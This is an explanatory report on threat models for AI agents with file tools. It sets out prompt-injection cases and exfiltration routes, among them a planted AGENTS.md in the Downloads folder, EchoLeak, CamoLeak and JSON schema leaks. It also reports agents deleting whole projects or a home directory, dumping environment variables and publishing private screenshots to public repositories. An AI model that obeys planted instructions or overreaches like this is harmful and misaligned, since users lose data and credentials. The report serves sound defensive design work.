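# Threat models for AI agents with file access: data theft and file tampering versus command injection

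## How agents use files, and what a threat model is

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop. Many agents sort folders, summarise documents or edit code. To do this, they need permission to read and change files on somebody's computer, and an attacker who can steer the agent can use the same permission. What the attacker can do depends on the agent's tools. If the agent can run any command, the attacker may be able to as well. If it can only list, read, write, move and delete files, the attacker cannot run commands unless another program later runs what the agent wrote, so the more likely harms are stolen secrets and altered or destroyed files.

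A threat model is a description of what the owners of a particular system want to protect, whom they want to protect it from, which routes could lead to harm, and what they do about each route.

### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, so an ordinary program, called the harness, opens files for it. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model outputs either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The harness runs the call, appends the result to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This cycle repeats until the output contains no tool calls.

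*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a small example from Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI that runs on the user's own machine. A user asks for an architecture diagram in the README, the text file that introduces a project. The model first makes a call to read the README, and the harness fetches the contents and appends them to the prompt. The model then makes another call containing the new text, the harness changes the file, and the model ends with a message saying the diagram has been added.

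The model never touches the disk itself, so the harness is the natural place for a check. The prompt is more vulnerable because, after the first call, it contains both the user's request and the text of the README, which a stranger may have written. Codex labels the parts of the prompt with roles that indicate how much weight each should carry, but the model still receives them as a single sequence of tokens (word fragments). Each new prompt also begins with the whole previous prompt, so a hostile sentence in a file the agent read at the third step is still in the prompt at the hundredth, unless the harness has condensed the conversation.

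### File tools and shell tools

In Bolin's example, the harness fetched the README with a shell tool, which runs any command the model writes. A file tool could also have fetched it. File tools perform fixed operations, such as listing, reading, searching, writing, moving or deleting files, and the model supplies only the details, such as a path or new text.

The user sees no difference, but the harness has more control over file tool calls than over shell commands. When the agent calls a file tool, the harness receives the operation and the path, and its own code opens the file. It can refuse any path outside the allowed folder, provided no misleading path gets past the check (a flaw known as path traversal). A shell command arrives as a string, which the harness passes to a command interpreter. Another program then starts and opens files without going through the harness. *Don't Let AI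 Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which also collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files, points out that a harness's rules for its file tools don't constrain shell commands.

Most harnesses try to filter the command strings instead. This is difficult because many different commands have the same effect, and a single command can do several things. For example, a harmless-looking command to build a project runs whatever the project's build script contains, which could include lines that read the user's login keys.

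Zhong and colleagues compared six major coding agents. All six offer both file tools and a shell tool, with different guards on each.

| Agent | File tools: writing inside the project folder | File tools: reaching outside it | Shell tool: default filter rules | Shell tool: sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | asks the user | asks the user | about 150 | optional |
| Codex CLI | allows | asks before reads, refuses writes | 120 | on, with fallback |
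| OpenCode | allows | asks the user | 10 | none |
| Gemini CLI | asks the user | refuses | 75 | optional |
| Cursor | allows | allows | none | on, with fallback |
| VS Code Copilot | asks the user | refuses | 122 | optional |

A sandbox is a restriction, outside the model's control, on which files a command can touch. "Fallback" means that when a command fails inside the sandbox, the harness offers to run it again without one. Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot have the strictest file tools in the table because those tools block all access outside the project folder. But both leave the shell sandbox off by default and rely on a filter on command strings to stop shell commands from reaching the same files.

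A builder therefore has to deliberately limit an agent to file tools. File tools cover a fixed set of operations, and agents use the shell for the rest; of the six products, only Cursor lists a file tool named for deletion. Some recent designs drop the file tools and keep only a shell. File tools can also come from outside the product, through servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to agents. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox covers only its own shell tool, and that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. How well an MCP file tool checks paths depends on the server's code.

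### Prompt injection and command injection

A prompt injection is text in the material a model reads that makes the model follow someone else's instructions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) lists what attackers could use it to do, including make unauthorised tool calls, obtain protected data, distort the agent's answer or exhaust its resources. One of the paper's case studies is an assistant that finds and moves files on request, for instance gathering every tax document into one folder. The attacker controls the names and contents of one or more files. The names matter because the agent reads them just by listing a folder.

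Prompt injection may be harder to fix than SQL injection, an older bug in which an attacker types database instructions into a form field meant for data and the database runs them. Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which put the input in a slot that the database engine never interprets as instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that comparing the two misleads people because a language model has no such slot. It predicts the next token from all the text so far. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV, and the candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, the request and the hidden line are both just text to the model. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fixed as completely as SQL injection has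 been.

Command injection, by contrast, is a flaw in ordinary software. MITRE's *CWE-77*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, lists three conditions: data enters a program from an untrusted source, the data becomes part of a string that the program executes as a command, and running the command lets the attacker do something they otherwise could not. In one of the catalogue's examples, a program displays a file by pasting its name into a command line. If the name contains a character that ends one command and begins another, which the programmer did not expect, the interpreter runs the rest as a new command. MITRE's first suggested fix is to use library calls instead of external processes, as a well-made file tool already does.

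Command injection and prompt injection can each occur without the other. The display program is open to command injection even though it contains no language model. If an agent with only file tools reads a planted note and then overwrites the user's accounts, it has suffered a prompt injection, though no interpreter ran anything. Both flaws can also occur in the same attack. If a search tool builds a command line from the search phrase, planted text could lead the model to supply a phrase that the interpreter runs as a command. Someone therefore has to check how a tool's code works, even if its name and description mention only files.

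Shell tools do not fit the definition of command injection well. The model writes the entire command and the tool is designed to run entire commands, so no input has escaped its intended place in a command. MITRE suggests treating this sort of function as an authorisation problem instead, which seems right for agents. Removing special characters from the input does not help when the whole input is a command. Designers need to settle who may decide what the tool runs.

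### What there is to lose

Security engineers usually group harms under confidentiality, integrity and availability. A breach of confidentiality means someone learns information they should not, a breach of integrity means someone changes information they should not, and a loss of availability means the rightful user cannot get information when they need it. These harms can occur separately, as when an attacker ruins a file without seeing its contents.

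MITRE lists loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as consequences of command injection, and plain file tools can cause all three. A read tool threatens confidentiality if the contents can reach an outsider. A write tool threatens integrity, and deleting a file or overwriting its only copy threatens availability. Removing the shell tool considerably narrows the means of attack, but all three kinds of harm remain possible.

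To judge how much harm an attack could do, David C recommends assuming the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the tools. With a file-only agent, that attacker could list, read, write, move and delete files in the folders the agent can reach, but do nothing else.

### The confused deputy

An attacker can use a program with write access to do serious damage without injecting a command. The classic case dates from the 1970s. Norm Hardy describes it in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) as a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

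Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a system directory named SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in SYSX, so the company's engineers had given it permission to write files anywhere in that directory. The billing records were in SYSX too. A user who had learned the billing file's name gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission and allowed the write, which replaced the billing records with debugging text.

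The user had entered a file name where the program accepted one. The compiler's code worked as its programmers intended, and the access check applied its rules correctly. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. It should have used the user's authority to write the debugging output and its own licence to write the statistics, but it had no way to specify which one a particular write relied on.

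The obvious patches do badly. The compiler could refuse output files in other directories, but users had good reasons to want those. It could refuse the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have had to extend the list with every new one. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, and soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy's own remedy is a capability in a technical sense: a token that both identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. The user hands the compiler a token for the output file, and a user who has no token for the billing records cannot hand one over. (In talk about agents, "capability" usually has its everyday sense of something the agent is able to do.)

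Least privilege, a design rule from the same decade, holds that every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires. This limits the damage from an error and leaves fewer programs to inspect when someone misuses a permission. The Tymshare compiler broke the rule because it needed only one file in SYSX but held a licence for the whole directory. A licence for the statistics file alone would have saved the billing records. It would not have removed the confusion, because a user could still have directed the debugging output to the statistics file, which Hardy notes needs protection too.

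An agent with file tools is in much the same position as the compiler. It holds the user's permission to read and write, and it takes in text that other people wrote. David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks its case is worse than the classical one, which programmers can repair. He therefore advises putting the limits in ordinary code around the model and keeping language models out of jobs where the remaining risk is unacceptable. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful. They believe a system can stay secure even if the model inside it is vulnerable, provided that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any action with harmful side effects. This condition is hard for a file agent to meet, because most of its useful actions are writes, moves and deletions, and a stranger may have written any file it opens.

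### Four questions

The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by fifteen practitioners, describes threat modeling as analysing representations of a system to highlight concerns about its security and privacy. Practitioners usually organise this analysis around four questions, which Shostack (2024) explains one at a time in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*.

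The first question is "What are we working on?" People often replace "working on" with "building", but Shostack objects that this pushes a team to analyse everything it has ever built instead of the part it is changing now. The narrower wording suits agents because their parts change easily. An MCP server can even change the tools it offers in the middle of a conversation, which changes the right answer to the question.

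The question "What can go wrong?" is deliberately plain so that people without security training can take part. For a file agent, a workable start is to ask how an attacker could use each tool to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability.

The third question is "What are we going to do about it?" A team can mitigate a risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it to someone else. Removing the shell tool eliminates some risks, while a backup only reduces the harm from losing a file. Shostack also counts a decision not to do something as a result, as long as the team knows why.

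The last question is "Did we do a good job?" The Threat Modeling Manifesto uses "good enough" instead, which is kinder to beginners, though Shostack worries that nobody can easily say what enough would be. This is difficult because security is a negative requirement, meaning that no unauthorised use should ever happen. To prove that, a team would have to show that it had anticipated every possible threat. A team can instead check that every tool and every source of text appears in the model, and then attack the agent to see whether the controls work.

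## Listing what the agent can do and who can influence it

To answer Shostack's question "What are we working on?" for an agent, its owner needs to list the tools the agent can use and the people whose text can reach the model. An attack needs something from both lists. *AgentXploit* (2026), which describes an automated system for testing agents by attacking them, defines an attack path as a feasible chain from a value the attacker controls to a sensitive operation, such as changing a file or running a command. If the owner forgets a tool or a source of text, the threat model will omit every attack path that runs through it.

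### The capability inventory

The list of tools has one row per tool. Each row records the operation, the paths the tool can reach, the operating-system account it runs under, where its output goes, and which other people or programs use the same files. Suppose a bookkeeper has an agent that files suppliers' invoices and updates the accounts. Its inventory might look like this:

| Tool | Operation | Paths it reaches | Account | Where output goes | Who else uses the files |
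|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| read | returns a file's text | invoices and accounts folders | the bookkeeper's | the prompt, and so the model's provider | suppliers, who upload invoices |
| search | returns matching lines | every folder on the computer | an indexing service's | the prompt, and so the model's provider | everyone with a login |
| write | creates or replaces a file | accounts folder | the bookkeeper's | the disk | the accounting program, which imports new files each night |
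| move | renames or relocates a file | invoices and accounts folders | the bookkeeper's | the disk | suppliers and the accounting program |
| delete | removes a file | invoices folder | the bookkeeper's | the disk | a sync program, which repeats the deletion on colleagues' computers |

The operation listed for each tool should come from its code or from a test, because names and descriptions leave a lot out. For example, a move tool may overwrite an existing file at the destination. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, collected descriptions of 1,856 tools from 100 MCP servers. About 65% gave only the tool's basic function, and 7% mentioned any security restriction. File-access tools made up 6% of the total and appeared in servers for many different purposes, so an agent may have file tools even if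 nobody thinks of it as a file agent.

The owner should write down all the paths the tool can reach, which are often more than the task needs. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists tools that can access a whole home directory when the task needs only one subfolder. Among the incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues could classify by location, 42% involved harm outside the project folder, to system files, personal files or secrets.

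The operating system account an agent runs under limits the damage it can do. If the harness's folder check fails, the operating system still blocks access to anything the account may not touch. But agents on a personal computer usually run with the user's own privileges, which normally cover the user's login keys and start-up files. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a testing environment for agents, warns that an agent with this access could use routine-looking file operations to leak credentials, copy private data or plant a lasting back door.

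A search for leaks begins with the output column. If the model runs on a provider's servers, any text the agent reads leaves the computer with the next prompt. Whether that text can also reach an attacker depends on the agent's outbound routes.

Surprises tend to appear in the last column. People who can write to a file can put text in front of the model, and programs that read a file may act on what the agent wrote there. In the bookkeeper's case, a false invoice could become a ledger entry overnight, before anyone has looked at it.

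*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends extending such an inventory into a "capability graph" that also records which data sources can influence the agent, which other agents it can start, and which person is accountable for it. One concern is that employees run agents and scripts under their own logins without registering them, so the organisation can't assess them.

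Surapani and colleagues also warn that an inventory can go out of date without anyone changing the agent's code. If somebody connects a new tool, or a tool server changes its descriptions, the agent can do more than its owner approved. They want each such change to require new approval. A file agent should also need new approval when its allowed folder is widened, or when a new program starts reading from a folder the agent writes to.

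### Who can put text in front of the agent

An attacker does not need to log in to the computer or call a tool. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) assumes an adversary who can only influence text that the agent processes. The list of possible attackers therefore starts with everyone who can write something the agent will read.

The people who can influence a file agent include anyone who wrote a document in the folders it can reach. In a software project, they include anyone whose contribution the maintainers have accepted and anyone who wrote outside code that the project has copied in. Websites can also influence the agent if it can read the folder where the browser saves downloads. Tool suppliers can too, because the model reads their descriptions and a dishonest supplier can misdescribe what a tool does. If the agent receives reports from other agents, anyone who can influence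 those agents can influence this one.

The list should also include the user. Surapani and colleagues include users who, through carelessness or malice, give instructions beyond their own authority. This hardly matters on a personal laptop, where the user could open the same files by hand. It matters a great deal when several people share an agent that runs under one account, because each of them can ask for files that the operating system would have refused them. Surapani and colleagues also list insiders who grant an agent overly broad credentials. These insiders may never write anything the model reads, but the access they grant affects how much an attacker gains by steering it.

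Some harm occurs without an attacker. Zhong and colleagues name the model as a cause in 168 of their 290 reports. The model took a wrong action in 130 reports, failed to follow the user's instructions in 56, and followed injected instructions in 21 (a report can fall under more than one heading). One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, but the agent deleted all the project's code. Another agent tried to delete a file named `~`, which is also shorthand for the user's home directory, and deleted the home directory.

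A threat model that considers only attackers would miss a large share of the damage people have reported. Still, error may not be six times as common as attack, as the reports might suggest. People notice a missing folder and complain about it in public, but they may not notice a stolen password because the original stays in place. In 8% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could judge the user's awareness, the user never noticed the harm. Those reports came from security researchers and typically involved silent theft of credentials.

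*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviews 21 systems for controlling what agents may do on a user's behalf. Six had no stated threat model, and three considered only data theft. According to the review, designing for a well-meaning but fallible agent also covers hostile outside text. This is reasonable for limits that the harness enforces, because the harness blocks a forbidden deletion whatever led the model to request it. It works less well for estimating risk, because an attacker picks the most valuable file and can try again, while an error hits a file more or less by accident.

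### A file in the Downloads folder

A case from October 2026 shows how an attacker's text can arrive without the user doing anything unusual. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* describes a coding agent on a customer's computer that tried to install a malicious package from npm, a public library of JavaScript code. Forever's monitoring software stopped the installation, and the firm traced the instruction to a file named AGENTS.md in the user's Downloads folder. AGENTS.md is an agent instruction file, which an agent loads as guidance, and many coding agents look for it in the folder where the user starts them. This one resembled ordinary engineering notes, and nobody knew how it had got there.

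Forever's researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, think a website is a plausible source of the customer's file. A web page can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click, and the page's owner chooses both the name and the contents. Operating systems block a downloaded program until the user approves it, but not plain text, because text used to be harmless until a person acted on it. The researchers built a page that showed the route works, but it remains an unconfirmed, possible explanation for the customer's file.

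It was a mistake to assume that a folder contains only what its owner put there, because Downloads can also contain files that others put there. The assumption is roughly true of a project folder, where the user can check an instruction file on the first day and expect it to stay the same. According to Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in folders it has marked as trusted, but it marks Downloads as trusted once the user has worked there.

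In Forever's tests, Codex carried out the planted instructions in more than 90% of attempts. Most of these runs used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once, on an isolated virtual machine. For Claude Code, they had to write a different file, which asked the agent to save a small change to its own settings. The change would have sent the user's login token to an attacker-controlled server, and Claude Code complied about half the time.

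KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) points out that Forever's post is also advertising, because the firm sells monitoring for AI agents, and that nobody has independently checked its figures. The same caution applies to the firm's estimate that about half of its customers run a coding agent inside Downloads. The basic weakness does not depend on these percentages, because it follows from two documented behaviours: a browser saves files without asking, and an agent loads instructions from the folder it starts in.

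An agent with only file tools could have read the same AGENTS.md but could not have installed the package, because that required running a command. It could, however, have made the settings change in the Claude Code test if the paths it could write to included the harness's settings, because that change was only a write to a file.

Weizman and Samet say that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, since the agents are meant to follow instruction files. The owner can still start the agent in a folder that only trusted people add files to. In the inventory, the "who else uses the files" entry for Downloads should read "any website that the user visits". If the agent can open a browser, the entry should also include any website that the agent visits, perhaps while nobody is watching.

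### What removing the shell tool changes

With both lists in hand, an owner can check whether a particular agent is really out of reach of command injection. The argument that it is goes like this:

1. Command injection needs a command interpreter and a route by which the attacker's input gets to it.
2. A file tool that does its work through library calls, such as the standard functions for opening or renaming a file, starts no interpreter.
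3. If all of the agent's tools work this way, no tool call can carry the attacker's text to an interpreter.
4. An attacker who steers the model is then left with the reads and writes that the tools permit.

Sun and colleagues classify a flaw by where the attacker's input ends up. If a file path ends up inside a shell command, the flaw is command injection. If it goes unchecked to a function that opens files, the flaw is path traversal. The same tool argument can therefore be open to either flaw. Replacing the shell command with a library call removes the command injection, but the programmer still has to check which folder the path leads to. Even if that check is perfect, an attacker can still misuse any file inside the allowed folder.

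The argument also fails outright under three conditions.

**A file tool calls a command-line program internally.** Sun and colleagues found this in bytebot, an open-source agent that operates a computer inside a container (an isolated environment). Its file-writing tool inserted the destination path into shell commands and ran them with administrator rights. The programmer had assumed that the path would not contain shell commands of its own. The tool's description did not mention a shell, so an owner who relied on it to fill in the inventory would have listed an ordinary write tool. Replacing the shell commands with a library call, MITRE's first suggestion, would fix the flaw, as would passing the program's arguments as a list that no shell interprets.

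Tools like this are common enough to look for. He, Patel and Wang (2026) observe in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* that MCP servers often wrap existing system utilities to offer them as tools. Automated checks that rely on descriptions are a poor substitute for reading the code. Sun and colleagues tested a Cisco scanner, which judges servers largely by their descriptions and settings, on 130 servers with known flaws and 130 without. It missed 95 of the flawed servers and flagged 32 of the sound ones. Their own system, which analyses the code and then tries the attack, missed 10 of the flawed servers and flagged none of the sound ones. The comparison is biased towards their system, which had already found 67 of the flawed servers, but it still shows that judging servers by their descriptions is unreliable.

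The model gives some accidental protection. In one of Sun and colleagues' tests, it kept changing a hostile path into a harmless one before passing it to the tool. After several rounds of rewording, the automated attacker got the path through unchanged, so an owner shouldn't count this behavior as a control.

If an agent also has a tool that runs commands, even the strictest file tool is little help, because its rules do not bind the other tool. Shell commands got around file-tool rules in 77 of Zhong and colleagues' reports. Tools other than a general shell can create the same problem, as researchers showed by combining the official Git and Filesystem servers for MCP. The owner therefore has to consider all the agent's tools together, including those from unrelated suppliers.

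**Another program acts on a file the agent can write.** Auto-run files, such as settings or start-up files, have contents that a program later executes or applies. If the agent's write tool can reach one, the attacker's text can get to an interpreter after the agent has finished, without any tool having run a command. Inspecting the tools' code won't reveal this, because the tools work correctly. The owner can find it only by checking which programs read the files the agent writes.

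### What counts of flaws can show

A survey of tool servers seems to support the view that file access is now a bigger problem than command injection. TrendAI's *Stars Don't Save You* (2026) collected data on 9,695 MCP servers from four public directories between November 2025 and March 2026, and matched them to security issues from an earlier scan of their code. Excluding servers whose only issue was a lack of authentication, it counted 2,259 servers with issues. These issues included 880 cases of arbitrary file access and 476 of command injection.

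TrendAI sells products that protect AI deployments, so it gains if readers think the danger is large. A more specific reason for caution is that only 4.1% of the findings sampled from the earlier scan were confirmed as exploitable. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser had an AI agent search the code of about 19,000 server repositories, and it flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities. A second pass, meant to remove hallucinations, left just over 15,000. The researchers gave a random sample of 2,287 of these to an agent running a different model, which kept 438. They reviewed the 438 by hand and confirmed 93.

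The true share could be somewhat higher, because nobody checked the 1,849 flags that the last agent threw out. Even so, TrendAI's total of 4,982 issues is far larger than the number its researchers reviewed by hand in the earlier study, and most of the 880 and the 476 are probably best read as places where a model flagged a possible flaw. Oliveira and Fiser estimate that between 600 and 1,650 repositories contain an exploitable vulnerability, with a central figure of about 770. They get the central figure by multiplying the number of repositories by 4.1%, although that percentage is a share of flags. Multiplying it by the 15,000 flags instead gives about 610 vulnerabilities.

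The ranking of the two kinds of flaw changes with the way researchers collect them:

| Source | How the flaws were collected | Total | Running commands or code | Reaching files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrendAI | AI scan of server code | 4,982 | 476 command injection | 880 arbitrary file access |
| Oliveira and Fiser | sample from the AI scan, confirmed by hand | 93 | 22.5% remote code execution | 19% path traversal |
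| Shi and colleagues | public vulnerability records and GitHub issues | 53 | 27 command injection | 9 path traversal |
| He and colleagues | public vulnerability records | 24 | 7 command injection, 4 remote code execution | 5 path traversal |

File access leads only in the unconfirmed AI scan. Among the flaws that Oliveira and Fiser confirmed by hand, code execution is slightly ahead, and it often arises because a server wraps a command-line utility. In Shi and colleagues' collection, command injection outnumbers path traversal three to one. The categories don't match exactly, and "arbitrary file access" may be broader than path traversal. The collection by He and colleagues also includes flaws in client programs and development kits as well as servers. The two smallest collections are not independent, since both drew on public vulnerability records up to February 2026. They also contain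 only flaws that someone thought worth reporting, which probably favours command injection because its consequences are so dramatic.

None of these numbers measures how often attacks occur. The number of people a flaw can expose depends on how many install the server, which may be none or thousands. A flaw may also be real but hard for an attacker to reach. Sun and colleagues scanned 39,884 server repositories and found 106 vulnerabilities, counting only those that their system could get a model to trigger with a visible effect.

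More basically, an attack on a file-only agent may not involve a flaw in any tool. A write tool can do damage while working as intended, as the Tymshare compiler did, and a scan of its code would find no flaw to count. The 880 cases of arbitrary file access therefore leave out misuse of files the agent is allowed to access, and a clean scan does not rule out such misuse.

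## How reading files leads to a data leak

When an agent reads a file, someone else may learn what it contains, a risk that is easy to overlook because the file itself doesn't change. No backup can reverse that exposure. As UT Austin's teaching slides *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta* put it, "disclosure has no undo". The owner therefore needs to work out who could end up with the contents of each file an agent can read.

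### Three events that people call a leak

People use the word "leak" for three events, which differ in who learns the secret.

1. **The agent opens a secret file.** The read tool returns the text to the harness. If the harness runs on the user's computer, nothing has left the machine yet, and the harness could still blank out a password before passing the text on.
2. **The secret enters the model's context.** The context is all the text the model receives in a prompt. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the provider now has the secret, and receives it again with each later prompt.
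3. **An outsider obtains the secret.** This takes an outbound route, meaning a path from the agent to a place where the outsider can read the data.

The second event is a disclosure to a service provider. It can break a contract or a privacy law, and the secret may stay in the provider's logs for a long time. It differs from theft because the user chose to send text to the provider.

Agents can easily disclose secrets to their model provider. On a personal blog, Roleke describes planting realistic fake secrets in six software projects and recording everything that Codex and Claude Code sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. When the prompt asked the agents to look around the code and help set it up, every agent sent at least one secret in every project on every run. Setup work gives an agent reason to open configuration files, so other tasks may expose less. Still, an owner should assume that the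 provider will eventually receive any secret the agent can read.

News reports often treat the three events as one. In November 2026, *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) described a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It collected all the computer's environment variables (settings that programs read when they start, which often include passwords) and later wrote that it had leaked live passwords. Collecting the variables was enough to put the passwords in the model's context, but a thief could have obtained them only if they also reached a place the thief could read.

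A secret can also leak to an outsider without entering the model's context. An agent with a move tool can put a confidential file in a public folder without opening it. A filter that looks for passwords in the prompt would find nothing, because only the file's name entered the context.

### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", gave a widely used rule for spotting this danger. According to Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines three things:

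- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any way for an attacker's text or images to reach the model
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data to the attacker

The untrusted content supplies the instruction, the private data is what the attacker wants, and the external communication sends that data to the attacker. Removing any one of the three stops this kind of attack. Willison lists seventeen cases between 2023 and 2025 in which researchers found the weakness in a real product, including ChatGPT, Slack and Amazon Q. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the external communication.

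It makes sense that vendors worked on the route by which data leaves, because people often use an agent precisely so that it can read private data and untrusted content, the other two ingredients. According to the UT Austin slides, the task tends to require one of the three. An agent that reviews a stranger's code has to read that code, so its owner must either keep secrets out of its reach or cut off its communication with the outside.

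The three ingredients may come from different tools, and Willison warns that MCP encourages people to combine tools from different suppliers. A single product can also supply all three. GitHub's official MCP server could read public issues that anyone could write, read private code, and publish proposed changes that anyone could see.

A file-only agent can get the first two ingredients from its read tool, which gives it private data and, if a stranger wrote any of the files, untrusted content. None of its tools contacts the internet, but other programs on the same computer do, and they can supply the third ingredient. A sync program uploads whatever appears in its folder, an editor may contact a server when it opens a file, and a chat window may fetch images. An owner who checks only the agent's tools will miss the third ingredient and wrongly conclude that the agent is safe.

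The trifecta also leaves out accidental leaks. To publish a secret by mistake, an agent needs only access to private data and a way to send it out, and several of the largest known leaks happened this way.

### Tracing a path

Instead of just counting ingredients, an owner can draw where data goes and look for a path that a stranger's text could steer.

1. **Draw the data flows.** Start from the inventory's "where output goes" column and draw an arrow from each tool to each destination. Then ask which programs copy data onward from there, and keep going until the data stops.
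2. **Mark the sensitive sources.** These include login keys, customer records and files of passwords. They also include some files that people rarely think of as secret. Radware's *The New .env* examined credentials that people had left in agent instruction files in public repositories. In two-thirds of the affected repositories, the key appeared in none of the project's other documentation. Someone who checked only the README and set-up guides would have missed it.
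3. **Mark the outbound routes.** A route is any chain of arrows that ends with someone other than the owner. For each one, note who can read the data at the far end and who chooses the destination.
4. **Mark where strangers' text comes in.** The list of people who can influence the agent already contains this information.
5. **Look for a path that the text can steer.** The stranger's text must be able to reach the model, the agent must be able to read or move a sensitive file, and the agent must be able to affect what travels along the route.

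The steering condition rules out some false alarms. A nightly backup discloses the whole disk to a storage company, but the agent cannot redirect the backup, and an attacker normally cannot open it. A folder with a public web address meets the condition because the agent decides what goes into it.

An agent can leak a secret that it read before it encountered any untrusted text. If it reads a password and later opens a hostile document in the same session, the password may still be in the prompt when the hostile instruction arrives. Checking only what the agent can open after it reads untrusted text can therefore miss secrets it has already read.

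Which defenses will work depends on who chooses where the data goes. An attacker who can make the agent contact any server will name their own, and a list of permitted servers would stop that. If the data always goes to a fixed place that outsiders can already read, such as a public folder, the attacker can wait for it to arrive there.

### Routes that remain without a shell tool

A file-only agent may still leak data through any of the following routes, depending on the programs around it. An agent with a second tool is no longer strictly file-only, but owners often add one without revisiting the threat model.

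| Route | What sends the data | Who receives it | Kind of event |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt | the harness | the model's provider | disclosure to a service provider |
| A reply with images or links | the chat window or browser | whoever runs the server at the address | attack |
| The words of a reply | the harness | the person talking to the agent | attack, if that person should not see the data |
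| A file that makes an editor contact a server | the editor | whoever runs the server | attack |
| A synced or public folder | the sync program or hosting service | everyone who can open the folder | attack or accident |
| A second tool, such as email | that tool | the recipient the model names | attack or accident |
| Logs and saved transcripts | the harness or a logging service | the service's staff, and anyone who later gets a copy | disclosure to a service provider, or an accident if someone publishes them |

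An agent can leak data through its replies. Many chat windows display formatted text, so a model can put a picture in its reply by writing the picture's web address. The window then requests the picture from the server at that address. Since an address can contain almost any text, the request can carry stolen data to whoever runs the server. A link works similarly but usually needs a click, unless the program fetches a preview automatically.

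EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in June 2025, allowed data to leak this way. Copilot could search the user's mail and documents, and the attack did not need a shell tool. As the UT Austin slides show, one email from an attacker was enough to make Copilot give away files. When Copilot later drew on that email to answer a question, the text in it could make Copilot put private data into an image address. The browser then fetched that address and sent the data out, contrary to the assumption that displaying an answer sends nothing.

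eSecurity Planet's *GitHub Copilot Flaw Exposed Private Code in CamoLeak* describes a similar flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat. The attacker hid an instruction in the description of a pull request (a proposed code change). Users did not see the text, but Copilot Chat read it, and Copilot Chat could also read every private repository open to the user who asked the question. According to Quilr (2026), GitHub then turned off images in Copilot Chat. That removed this route for leaking data, although hostile text could still reach the model through other parts of a project.

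An agent's reply can also leak data if the person talking to the agent is the attacker. NVIDIA describes tests in which network restrictions stopped its testers from sending credentials out directly, so they gradually led the agents into showing the credentials in the chat. These agents could run commands, but a read tool that can open a password file creates the same problem. The problem arises when customers or colleagues share an agent that can open files they can't, but not when the owner is the only user.

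An agent can leak data by writing a file that makes an editor contact a server. In December 2025 the researcher Ari Marzouk disclosed more than thirty flaws in AI coding tools under the name IDEsaster. One of them, summarised by the security news site The Hacker News, required only reading and writing files. It used JSON, a common format for settings and data. A JSON file can give a web address for its schema, which describes what the file should contain, and some editors fetch the schema automatically to check the file. Injected text could make an agent read a sensitive file and then write a JSON file whose schema address pointed to the attacker's server. The editor's request for the schema then sent the data to that server.

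The finding affected Cursor, Roo Code, JetBrains Junie, GitHub Copilot, Kiro.dev and Claude Code. These products have more than file tools, but the attack used only tools for reading, searching and writing files. It is the clearest of these cases for a file-only agent because the agent never contacted the network at all. The developers had assumed that a file does nothing until someone runs it. Marzouk's explanation is that makers of AI coding tools left the underlying editor out of their threat models, since its features had seemed safe for years. An editor can close the route by asking the user before it contacts an address that it found in a file. (Other IDEsaster flaws turned a write to a settings file into a running command.)

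An agent can leak a file by writing or moving it into a synced or public folder that outsiders can open. It might do so because of an injected instruction, or because this seemed a convenient way to finish the task.

*Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* (Heaton, 2026) describes a large accident of the second kind. The security firm Glow found over 13,000 private screenshots from at least 300 organisations in public GitHub repositories. Some showed customers' billing records and an internal payments console. Developers had asked coding agents for before-and-after pictures of their changes. GitHub's command-line program could add text to a pull request but not a picture, so the agents created new public repositories, put the screenshots there and linked to them.

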